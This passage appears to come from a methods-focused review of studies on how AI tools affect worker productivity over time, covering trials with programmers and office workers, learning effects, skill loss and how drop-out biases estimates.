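Hao He, who led the Cursor research, also led a study with almost the opposite result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 months of records from 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year. The measure of productivity was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted per engineer each month.

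The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output even more, by a factor of 2.3, so changes in staff do not explain the rise.

He and his colleagues then estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing developers before and after they started using Cursor or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to leave out people with fewer than three active months, which left 564 developers, 113 of whom never used either tool. The estimated gain was 51% three months after a developer started, 55% after six months and 99% after nine.

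The researchers argue that short studies capture only an initial jump of about 12% and miss the growth that follows. But they calculated the 12% for a developer with no prior use. By their monthly estimates, a three-month study would already have found a gain of around 50%.

It is also hard to say how much of the later growth came from practice. The company's logs of AI use began in February 2025, so nobody could reach nine months of recorded use before November 2025, when Anthropic released a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The nine-month estimate therefore reflects both more experienced users and better AI. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked for jumps in output after each new model. As a check, they tested an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. The invented release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded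 that the data could not isolate the effect of better models.

Developers who had accumulated more AI-written code also produced more pull requests. Practice may have made the AI more useful to them, but someone who writes a lot of software will accumulate a lot of AI-written code even if practice doesn't help.

The choice of method changes the answer considerably. A single average effect over all months of use comes out as follows:

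| Method | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Baseline regression | 42% |
| Same regression, with a separate baseline for each calendar month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna (newer method) | 18%, not statistically significant |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (newer method) | 14%, borderline |

He and colleagues argue that the newer methods give estimates that are too low because they attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They may be right, since few developers were still without AI by then, and some of those classed as non-users may have used tools that the company did not log, a form of contamination. But the worked example suggests that older methods should underestimate a growing benefit, and here they gave higher estimates than the newer methods. The evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence on how much it did, or on whether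 the benefit to an individual kept growing.

A pull request is also only a rough measure of useful work, especially when management has made it a target. The researchers found no sign that people were splitting their work to raise the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes. But spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If the lighter reviewing let through faults that take a year to surface, the study ended too early to find them.

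Much of the difference from the open-source projects is probably due to the setting. The company paid for unlimited AI use and its staff had a public target to meet, while open-source volunteers can drop a frustrating tool at any time. Developers at the company also used newer models. Even there, the gain was 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

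*Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, followed three software teams at a consulting firm for about 13 months. After the teams got AI tools, their measured performance and the developers' own sense of efficiency rose, but activity such as commits stayed flat, so counting only commits would have shown no benefit. The researchers compared each team with its own past and had no control group, so something else that changed during the year could have caused the improvement.

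The researchers started with ten candidate projects. They excluded two partly because they expected little engagement from the staff, and three because they could not extract the data. They lost two more during the study when client confidentiality rules blocked access. Teams that welcomed the research may also have been keener on AI than those that did not.

### Six months with Copilot, including people who never used it

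*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial among these studies, covering 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft. At each firm, workers with Copilot and those without it started the trial on the same date, which avoids the problem of staggered adoption.

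In the first weeks, 55% of the people with access to Copilot used it in a given week, but by the last two months this had settled at around 37%. Ten per cent never used it, and only 1.6% used it every week. Use also varied widely between employers. At one firm, workers used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. A worker's firm predicted use much better than their industry or how they had worked before.

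Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who had access but didn't use it. The reduction appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the six months, even though the share of people using the tool fell by about a third. Perhaps those who stopped using it had never saved much time, or those who continued got better at using it. The published averages are consistent with either explanation.

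Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. They calculate this as a complier effect, assuming that occasional users saved nothing. Someone who used Copilot in four weeks out of ten probably did save some time, so 3.6 hours is likely too high.

The email measurements may also overstate the time Copilot saved. Microsoft's software recorded time on email when people opened messages to read them. If a worker read a Copilot summary elsewhere and opened fewer messages, the software may have missed some of their reading time.

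Copilot made no significant difference to the total time people spent in meetings, although they used it most in meetings. Attendance at large meetings rose, but mainly in the first month, and the researchers suspect that the extra meetings were Copilot training sessions. Researchers might have concluded from a one-month trial that AI causes more large meetings.

Dillon and colleagues think people changed the parts of their work that they could change alone. A worker can handle an inbox differently without asking anyone, but shortening a meeting requires agreement from colleagues, most of whom did not have Copilot. For half of the workers with Copilot, fewer than 12% of their close colleagues also had it. If the larger gains require whole departments to reorganise, a six-month study with scattered licences would not detect them.

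### Two years of Danish pay records

The longest follow-up tracks pay and hours, which are less directly tied to the work itself. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seem especially useful, including software development, teaching and office work. They linked the answers to official monthly records up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared.

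A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how each group's pay and hours changed over time, found that chatbots had an average effect close to zero. The results rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the technology earned about 9% more than similar non-users without that encouragement, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT existed.

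The researchers also found no detectable rise in pay among daily users, people who said AI saved them over an hour a day, or people who were already using chatbots in late 2023.

This is weak evidence about whether gains in output last. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at only 3% in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the research. If employers passed two-thirds of that on to workers, pay would rise by 2%, about the smallest rise the study could detect. Employers may pass on much less. In the 2026 version, 85% of chatbot users said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, which could benefit employers without raising wages.

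The survey did not record the month each person started using AI, so the researchers counted time from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 for everyone. Someone who first tried a chatbot in October 2024 therefore counts as a user for the full two years. The result for people who were already using chatbots in late 2023 is less affected by this problem, since they had at least a year of potential practice.

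Chatbot users did become steadily more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, and by December 2024 the gap was equivalent to about 4% of a full-time job. The two groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release. AI may help people take on unfamiliar work, but people who have just changed jobs may also have more reason to try a chatbot.

Many workers in Denmark also did not use chatbots, and again this depended heavily on the employer. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had ever used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. A trial at a firm that promotes chatbots may therefore show lasting use that would not occur elsewhere.

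About 115,000 people received the invitation, and roughly one in five responded. Keen users of AI might have been more willing to respond, which is a form of selective participation. Humlum and Vestergaard tested for this by randomly varying the reward for taking part, and found that willingness to respond made little difference to their results.

### Feeling more productive

If people still feel more productive after six months of using AI, that does not show that they are working faster, or that they ever were. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it.

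Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked professional software engineers the same core questions in October 2024 and April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, and the researchers matched 95 people across both. The engineers rated AI's effect on their productivity positively both times, but their ratings of what it was like to work with AI got worse, especially for mental effort and the ability to concentrate without interruption.

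The decline in experience is hard to attribute to a better memory of life before AI, and it fits with early enthusiasm wearing off. The stable productivity ratings are less informative because participants rated how their productivity had changed since they began using AI, and the researchers deliberately left "productivity" undefined. An engineer who felt much faster in the first week and slightly faster six months later could truthfully answer "better" both times.

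The panel also lost people who might have answered differently. Of the 158 original respondents, 63 (40%) are missing from the matched group. Only people who were currently using AI coding assistants could complete either questionnaire, so an engineer who tried one in October, found it useless and gave it up by April could not complete the second. The follow-up would therefore have left out the people most likely to say that the benefit had gone, even if everyone invited had responded.

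Most of the engineers (82%) said they spent less time writing code, and Vella and Blincoe found that effort had moved towards directing the AI and checking and correcting its output. This shift may be why someone can feel more productive while enjoying the work less. It also makes early and late ratings harder to compare, because people are rating a different job.

### Why a stable average across years does not settle the question

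A chart in the programming meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues could easily be misread as showing that the benefit of AI does not fade. They ordered its productivity studies by publication year, from 2022 to 2025, and recalculated the average each time they added one. The average settled at 0.331 standard deviations.

But the chart shows results from different studies over time and doesn't track the same users. Suppose every programmer's gain disappeared after three months, and researchers tested a new group of programmers for one afternoon each year. The average gain would stay stable because no study would last long enough for the loss to appear.

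A running average also becomes harder to move as studies accumulate, so the last few of its 16 estimates could differ noticeably from the earlier ones without changing it much. Maier and colleagues suggest that the stable figure may mean that neither better models nor greater AI literacy is the main source of productivity gains. The chart cannot show that either, because studies from different years may also differ in setting, which made a large difference in the same meta-analysis, and the chart does not track the same people as they gain experience.

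## Do people get more from AI with practice?

People probably get more from AI with practice, but there is little evidence on how much. Long-term users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, succeed with it more often than newcomers, though this may be partly because people who got little from it stopped using it. A growing gap between how well people work with AI and without it can also be misleading, because they may be getting worse at working without it.

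### Why a short study might understate the benefit

A short study favours the group working without AI, because only the AI group has to cope with an unfamiliar way of working. A test comparing touch-typing with handwriting on the first day of a typing course would favour handwriting for the same reason.

People also organise their work around what they can do without AI. A programmer who normally finishes one task before starting the next might eventually learn to hand three tasks to AI agents and check each as it comes back. Few people would discover this in a two-hour session, and a trial that times one task at a time would not measure the benefit. Developers' estimated gain at the software company kept growing for nine months, which fits this argument, although better models also came out in that period.

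There is also a logical reason to expect people to get more from AI with practice. Someone who is free to ignore an AI tool and knows exactly when it saves time should never be slower for having it. So if optional AI slows people down, either they care about something other than speed or they are misjudging when to use it. Experience ought to correct the misjudgment.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

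In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

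Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use generative AI for each task. When it was allowed, they could choose any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took an average of two hours each.

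When tasks are randomised instead of people, each programmer's work without AI serves as the comparison for their work with it, so 16 participants are enough for a usable answer. The comparison becomes less reliable if using AI makes programmers worse at working without it.

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts surveyed by METR had forecast savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

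The raw averages differed by more than 19%. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(predicted time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not. The percentage change in time is then e^β - 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

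Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and the rest on prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on kinds of tasks they already knew well. Becker and colleagues suspect that AI had little to add for people who knew their projects so well, and that it performed poorly with so much old code.

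Drop-out does not seem to explain the result. The programmers failed to finish seven of the tasks assigned without AI and six of those assigned with it. Among programmers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%. The programmers deliberately abandoned another 24 tasks, most often because a task turned out to be too hard. The researchers reviewed these and found no connection between abandoning a task and whether AI was allowed.

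The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools. Most of the work took place in February and March, and AI developers have since released much stronger models. Becker and colleagues also thought a large speedup was quite possible in small new projects or unfamiliar code, even with the tools of the time.

The trial also shows a weakness in the logical argument about optional AI. People can correct a mistake only if they notice it, and these programmers thought AI was helping. Some may have preferred easier work to faster work, since 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

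### Were the programmers still learning?

Nearly all the participants had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Simon Willison, a software engineer, argued in a blog post with the same title as the paper that getting a real boost from AI takes much more practice than people expect. In this view, the trial mainly measured programmers early in the learning process, when they were still slow with the tools.

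Becker and colleagues had checked for this in several ways. Programmers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each person's first AI-allowed tasks, up to the first eight, made no meaningful difference either. But the programmers completed only 8.5 such tasks each on average, so the check that left out eight relied on the few people who completed the most.

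The researchers also sorted tasks by how many hours of Cursor experience the programmer had at the time, counting use before the trial and time spent on AI-allowed tasks during it. They saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Only one programmer appeared to have more than 50 hours, and that programmer was faster with AI. *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, highlighted this programmer's 38% gain in speed.

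A second programmer then told METR about a mistake in reporting past use, and turned out to have over 100 hours of experience before the trial. This programmer was slower with AI. According to a footnote in the revised paper, including both programmers changes the estimated time saving for the most experienced group from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

One person was faster and one was slower, so the trial provides almost no evidence about extensive practice. Someone new to Cursor would have spent only about 20 hours on AI-allowed tasks during the trial. The results suggest that this much practice was not enough for these programmers on these projects, but 500 hours might be. People who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to take part because they would have to work without it on half their tasks, so the trial may have missed some of the most practised users.

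Nate Rush, one of the researchers, answered the learning-curve objection in a reply that Willison published. Rush pointed out that some earlier studies had found speedups among programmers with no more experience with their tools, so inexperience alone could not explain this trial's slowdown. More than 90% of the participants had reasonable prompting experience, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill. Cursor is also very similar to VS Code, an editor most of them already used. The expert forecasters knew how experienced the participants were and still expected large time savings.

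The comparison with earlier studies is the best of these points, but several of those studies used simpler tasks. GitHub's web-server exercise required no knowledge of an existing project, while getting useful help with a million lines of old code may take much more practice. The forecasts show that experts didn't expect a steep learning curve, which is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Rush accepted that some skills might emerge only after hundreds of hours and that the trial could not test this.

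### Do long-term users succeed more often?

AI companies can observe far more people than any trial can. For its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) took conversations with Claude from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and was about 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

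Both groups used Claude in the same week, so the gap does not come from longer-term users having had better models. The comparison resembles Google's same-date test of experienced and new users, but sign-up dates were not randomly assigned, so early adopters may have been more capable from the start. Anthropic also points out that the data leave out people who signed up long ago and then stopped using Claude.

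Drop-out alone could make users appear to improve with practice. Suppose 100 people sign up for a chatbot. Half of them succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, so the average success rate is 60%. Over six months, five people from the first group and 35 from the second leave. If the remaining users all have the same number of conversations, the average is now 65%. It has risen by 5 percentage points even though no one's own success rate has changed.

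Anthropic's adjustments for task and country would not remove this bias, because people doing the same task in the same country can differ in ability and patience. The measure of success is also uncertain, because Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Experienced users may state their goals more clearly, making success easier for Claude to recognise as well as easier to achieve. Sign-up date is a crude measure of practice, since someone who joined a year ago may have used the tool only twice.

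Successive groups of new users also differ. People who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. Anthropic notes that early adopters often arrived with demanding technical uses, while later ones brought more casual requests, such as sports scores and food for a party. The gap therefore may not mean that people move on to more serious work as they gain experience.

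A company could partly separate these explanations by following a group of people who signed up at the same time and continuing to count those who leave. If it stops counting them, average activity can rise just because light users have left. Even if people do use the AI more over time, they may not benefit more from it.

Researchers could test the effect of AI literacy more cleanly by giving everyone the same AI tool, training a randomly chosen half, and comparing the two groups, with everyone kept in the group they were assigned to. METR gave all its participants basic training in Cursor, so its trial can't show what training contributed.

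We know a little about which habits training might teach. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes an evaluation in which professionals worked with AI agents. Those who clarified their goals tended to get better results, while the number of exchanges with the agent made no clear difference. A course could teach people to clarify their goals, but the professionals who did so may have got better results only because they understood the task better.

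### When people get worse at working without AI

Rush also suggested in the same reply that heavy use of AI might make programmers worse at working without it, which would increase the measured speedup even if they worked no faster with AI.

Suppose a task takes a programmer 100 minutes without AI and 80 minutes with it. The table shows three possible outcomes after a year of regular use.

| Situation | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Measured saving |
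|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Better at using AI | 100 | 67 | 33% |
| Worse at working alone | 120 | 80 | 33% |
| Better at working alone | 90 | 80 | 11% |

A trial in which each person works both with and without AI would show the same 33% time saving for the programmer who got better at using AI and for the one who got worse at working without it. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if researchers publish the times as well as the percentage.

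AI now saves the programmer who lost skill 33% of the time they would need without it. But an employer deciding whether to introduce AI needs to compare that programmer with someone who never adopted it. If that person still takes 100 minutes, the saving is 20%, the same as at the start.

A study can also understate the saving from AI. If a programmer learns from the AI's suggestions and cuts their unaided time to 90 minutes, their measured saving will be only 11%, although the saving compared with a person who never used AI is still 20%. This may have happened with the support agents who seemed to work faster even when their assistant was down.

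A separate control group avoids both errors if its members have continued to work without AI, but not if researchers recruit regular AI users and take their tools away for the study. Programmers who are used to working without AI may be getting harder to find. METR (2026) quotes a participant in its later trial who compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

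### Learning a new skill with AI

The fullest evidence on programmers comes from a study of them learning a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a little-known Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme. They randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone was told to finish two tasks as fast as they could, within 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

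The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. With only 26 people in each group, the true loss could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 points. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them more.

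The AI group was only slightly faster, taking about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the control group, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The difference was not statistically significant. However, four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the time limit may have hidden some of the AI's advantage.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

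| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

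People who used the AI to understand the code did about as well on the quiz as the control group, which averaged around 65%. But they chose their own approach, and programmers who ask about concepts may be better learners anyway. The groups were very small, and the highest-scoring one had only two people.

The fastest group was also among those that learned least. In a short uplift study that measured only time, these four people would have looked like the best users of AI, even though they might struggle most if they later had to find a bug in the code.

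The experiment did not show that anyone lost a skill they already had. It tested knowledge immediately after the tasks and did not time people on another Trio task without AI, so we can't say how much the weaker learning would inflate a later measurement of uplift. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a paper on coding agents, also reports higher productivity but poorer understanding.

### Does existing skill fade?

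Evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker. Riva and colleagues describe a study of doctors who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. After they began using AI routinely, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The doctors may have lost some skill, but AI was not assigned at random, so the two sets of patients may have differed. The system was also an image detector, not a chatbot.

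A randomised trial reported by Riva and colleagues followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms for three months, then gave them a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant did better on the task than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafting more than the senior lawyers' while they had it.

People may perform poorly just after AI is taken away without having lost any skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues found that people did worse on their own after only about ten minutes with an assistant, which is very little time to lose an ability. Some may just have been less willing to make the effort.

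The tool's design also matters. In a school experiment that Riva and colleagues review, students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got 48% better grades in practice but did 17% worse than the control group on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. In another experiment, undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without AI, and the gain was still there a week later.

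Companies' usage records cannot show which of these outcomes is more common, because they cover only work that people do with AI. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) proposes testing what consenting users can do without AI and linking the results to their usage records. The study would also randomly vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

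## How does drop-out distort the estimate?

Drop-out distorts the estimate when the people who leave would have scored differently from those who stay, unless the effects on the AI group and the comparison group cancel out. It can make AI look more or less helpful than it is, and counting how many people left isn't enough to tell which.

### One trial with 35 missing results

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 100 people to use an AI system and 100 to work without it. Each person attempts one task. In the AI group, 90 people finish the study and 60 of them succeed. In the control group, 75 finish and 45 succeed.

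Comparing only the finishers gives success rates of 66.7% (60 of 90) in the AI group and 60% (45 of 75) in the control group, so AI seems to add 6.7 percentage points. Keeping all 200 people and counting everyone who left as a failure gives 60% and 45%, a benefit of 15 points. The second estimate is more than double the first because the control group lost more people, so counting drop-outs as failures is not always the cautious choice.

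Sometimes 15 is the right answer. If a study tests whether people can carry out a difficult laboratory procedure, someone who gives up has failed, and no result is missing. But someone who left to go on holiday might have succeeded, so their result is unknown.

Let a be the share of the 10 people missing from the AI group who would have succeeded, and c the same share for the 25 missing controls. The effect in percentage points is then

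effect = (60 + 10a) - (45 + 25c) = 15 + 10a - 25c

Counting drop-outs as failures sets a and c to zero. Comparing only finishers amounts to assuming that the drop-outs would have done as well as the finishers in their own group, which sets a to 2/3 and c to 0.6. Nobody observed a or c, so the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about them.

| Assumption about the people who left | Effect of AI (points) | Whom it describes |
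|---|---|---|
| They resemble the finishers in their group | +6.7 | Everyone |
| They would all have failed | +15 | Everyone |
| They resemble finishers in their group with similar pre-test scores | +11.7 | Everyone |
| AI never causes anyone to leave (Lee bounds) | 0 to +20 | People who would finish either way |
| None | -15 to +38 | People who would finish either way |
| None (worst-case bounds) | -10 to +25 | Everyone |

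The third row uses pre-test scores, which are introduced below. None of the figures allows for chance, which matters in a trial this small. The 6.7-point figure alone has a margin of error of about ±15 points.

### When missing results do no harm

Statisticians classify missing results by why they are missing. If a power cut ends some sessions, their results are missing completely at random. The people who finish are then a smaller but representative sample of their group, so the estimate is less precise but not biased.

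Results are "missing at random" if leaving depends only on things the researchers recorded. For example, people with low pre-test scores may leave more often, but among people with the same score, those who leave would have done as well as those who stay. The raw comparison may then be biased, but the analyst can correct it using the pre-test scores.

The hardest case is missing not at random, where leaving depends on the person's result even after allowing for everything recorded. For example, someone might quit on realising that their program will never work. Hazewinkel, Tilling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout as an indicator of missing-not-at-random* that no statistical test can distinguish this case from the previous one. Such a test would need the missing results.

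One suggested warning sign of selective drop-out is a difference between the two groups in how widely scores vary. Random assignment gives both groups about the same spread at the start. If AI raised everybody's score by the same amount, the spreads would stay equal, so a difference among the finishers would suggest selective drop-out. But AI often helps some people more than others. For example, the least experienced support agents gained most from their assistant, which could narrow the spread of performance even if nobody left.

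### Which way the bias runs

For any outcome that researchers average, the error from comparing finishers is

error = m(AI) × [finishers(AI) - leavers(AI)] - m(control) × [finishers(control) - leavers(control)]

Here m is the share of a group that left, and the brackets contain the average score of its finishers and the average score that its leavers would have got. Losing many people doesn't distort the estimate if these averages are the same, but losing even a few can distort it if the averages are very different.

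| Who leaves | What happens to the averages | Measured benefit of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak performers in the AI group | AI average rises | Too large |
| Strong performers in the AI group | AI average falls | Too small |
| Weak performers in the control group | Control average rises | Too small |
| Strong performers in the control group | Control average falls | Too large |

All four are plausible. Weak performers may leave the AI group because they can't get the tool to work, or leave the control group because they have no help. Strong performers may find an AI tool a nuisance. In the control group, they may be used to AI and resent working without it. (Refusals before random assignment do not create this bias.)

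If weak performers drop out of both groups, the average performance of those who remain rises in each. The rise equals the share of participants who leave multiplied by the gap in average performance between those who stay and those who leave. The trial overstates the benefit of AI if the rise is larger in the AI group and understates it if the rise is larger in the control group. AI might well keep weak performers in the study by helping them through the task. Mainly the control group would then lose them, and the trial would understate the benefit.

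When struggling participants drop out of the control group, the apparent effect of AI shrinks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses this case as its example of attrition in an appendix, but wrongly concludes that it inflates the effect.

In the invented trial, suppose all 25 people missing from the control group would have failed, while the 10 missing from the AI group would have done as well as its finishers. The true success rates are then 45% for the control group and 66.7% for the AI group, so AI adds 21.7 percentage points. Comparing only finishers gives a difference of 6.7 points, because the control group's rate rose from 45% to 60% when its struggling members left.

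The appendix's example is still wrong if the study measures time instead of success. If the slowest people in the control group leave, that group's average time falls and AI appears to save less time. The appendix's conclusion would be right only if struggling people left the AI group or the most able people left the control group. The mistake matters in safety work because a reader who followed the appendix would lower an estimate of how much AI helps with dangerous tasks when that estimate was already too low.

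### Equal drop-out rates can hide a large bias

Drop-out can distort the estimate even when both groups lose the same share of people. Suppose AI has no effect, and 60 of the 100 people in each group would succeed. Twenty people then leave each group. Those who leave the AI group would all have failed, so 60 of its 80 finishers succeed (75%). Those who leave the control group would all have succeeded, so only 40 of its 80 finishers succeed (50%). Comparing only the finishers makes AI appear to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points.

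This is an extreme case, but it shows the weakness of judging a trial by its drop-out rates. The best-known standard for doing so comes from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education service that reviews research on teaching. It considers the share of all participants whose results are missing and the difference between the two groups' drop-out rates.

The standard allows a smaller difference between the groups' drop-out rates when overall drop-out is higher. The HHS Office of Population Affairs (2023), part of the US health department, uses the standard to review programmes for preventing teenage pregnancy. Its limits allow the groups' rates to differ by about 6 percentage points when 10% of the overall sample is missing, but by only about 4 when 30% is missing. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Standards Handbook, Version 4.0* (2017) has separate limits for reviewers who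 make "optimistic" or "cautious" assumptions about the likely bias.

The first invented trial is well outside the What Works Clearinghouse's chart of acceptable drop-out. It lost 17.5% of its participants overall, and its two groups' drop-out rates differ by 15 percentage points, while the chart only goes up to a difference of 11. But the trial of the useless tool passes, with 20% missing overall and the same drop-out rate in both groups.

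The limits come from a statistical model of how strongly people's outcomes are related to their chance of staying in a study. Deke and Chiang (2017) believe this may have been the first time a federal evidence review used such a model, backed by data, to limit attrition bias. A later What Works Clearinghouse analysis recalculated the expected bias at the limits under different assumptions about that relationship. The standard is a reasonable screen if the relationship is moderate and similar in both groups. An AI trial may not meet these conditions, because people in one group can leave out of frustration with the tool while different kinds of people leave the other group because they lack one.

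### How far off could the answer be?

Researchers can calculate worst-case bounds by filling in the missing results with the best and worst possible values. This avoids assumptions about why people left. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed a general version of the method.

The effect in the invented trial would be lowest if everyone missing from the AI group would have failed and everyone missing from the control group would have succeeded. The success rates would then be 60% with AI and 70% without it, so AI would reduce success by 10 points. The opposite assumptions give the highest possible effect, with rates of 70% and 45%, a gain of 25 points.

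The range is 35 points wide, which is the 10% missing from one group plus the 25% missing from the other. Narrowing it requires a further assumption. The method also works only for outcomes with a lowest and highest possible value, such as success rates. The time someone would have taken on an unfinished task has no natural maximum, so the bounds on a time saving could be infinitely wide.

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) shows how to narrow the range with a single assumption about drop-out, called monotonicity. The assumption is that the treatment affects people's decision to stay in one direction only. In the invented trial, AI may lead some people to stay, but it must not cause anyone to leave who would have finished without it. Every 100 people then fall into three types.

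| Type | Number | Finishes with AI? | Finishes without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would finish either way | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| Finishes only with AI | 15 | Yes | No |
| Would leave either way | 10 | No | No |

All 75 control finishers belong to the first type. The 90 AI finishers are a mixture of the first two, and the analyst wants to remove the extra 15 to make the groups comparable. The share to remove is

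(0.90 - 0.75) / 0.90 = 1/6

Nobody knows which 15 of the 90 AI finishers to remove, so Lee's method calculates the effect for both extremes. If all 15 succeeded, 45 of the remaining 75 succeeded, or 60%, which equals the control group's rate, so the effect is zero. If all 15 failed, 60 of the remaining 75 succeeded, or 80%, and the effect is 20 points.

Lee bounds apply only to the people who would finish with or without AI. That may be enough for an employer whose staff must complete their work. It is less useful to someone worried about misuse, because it leaves out the 15 people who finish only with AI, and they are part of the danger.

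The method removes people from the data instead of guessing missing values, so it also works for outcomes with no maximum. Lee developed it to study the effect on wages of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Only people in work had wages to observe, and over 40% of the sample had no job in the final week of the four-year follow-up. Under worst-case bounds, the programme could have done anything from halving wages to more than doubling them. Using his method, Lee could statistically reject effects below -3.7% and above 11.2%.

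At week 90, Lee's range was only 4.2% to 4.3%, although about 54% of wages were missing. The range is this narrow when almost equal shares of the two groups have results, because the method then removes almost nobody. If the shares are exactly equal, monotonicity implies that the finishers in both groups are the same type of person, so a direct comparison is fair. The trial of the useless tool violates monotonicity because AI drove some people out and kept others in.

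### What if AI drives some people away?

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for an AI trial. The same tool may keep one person in the study by helping when they are stuck, and frustrate another, who would have managed alone, into dropping out. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether the assumption holds, and that researchers often find the bounds too wide even when it does. Okamoto's alternative relaxes monotonicity but adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution of outcomes.

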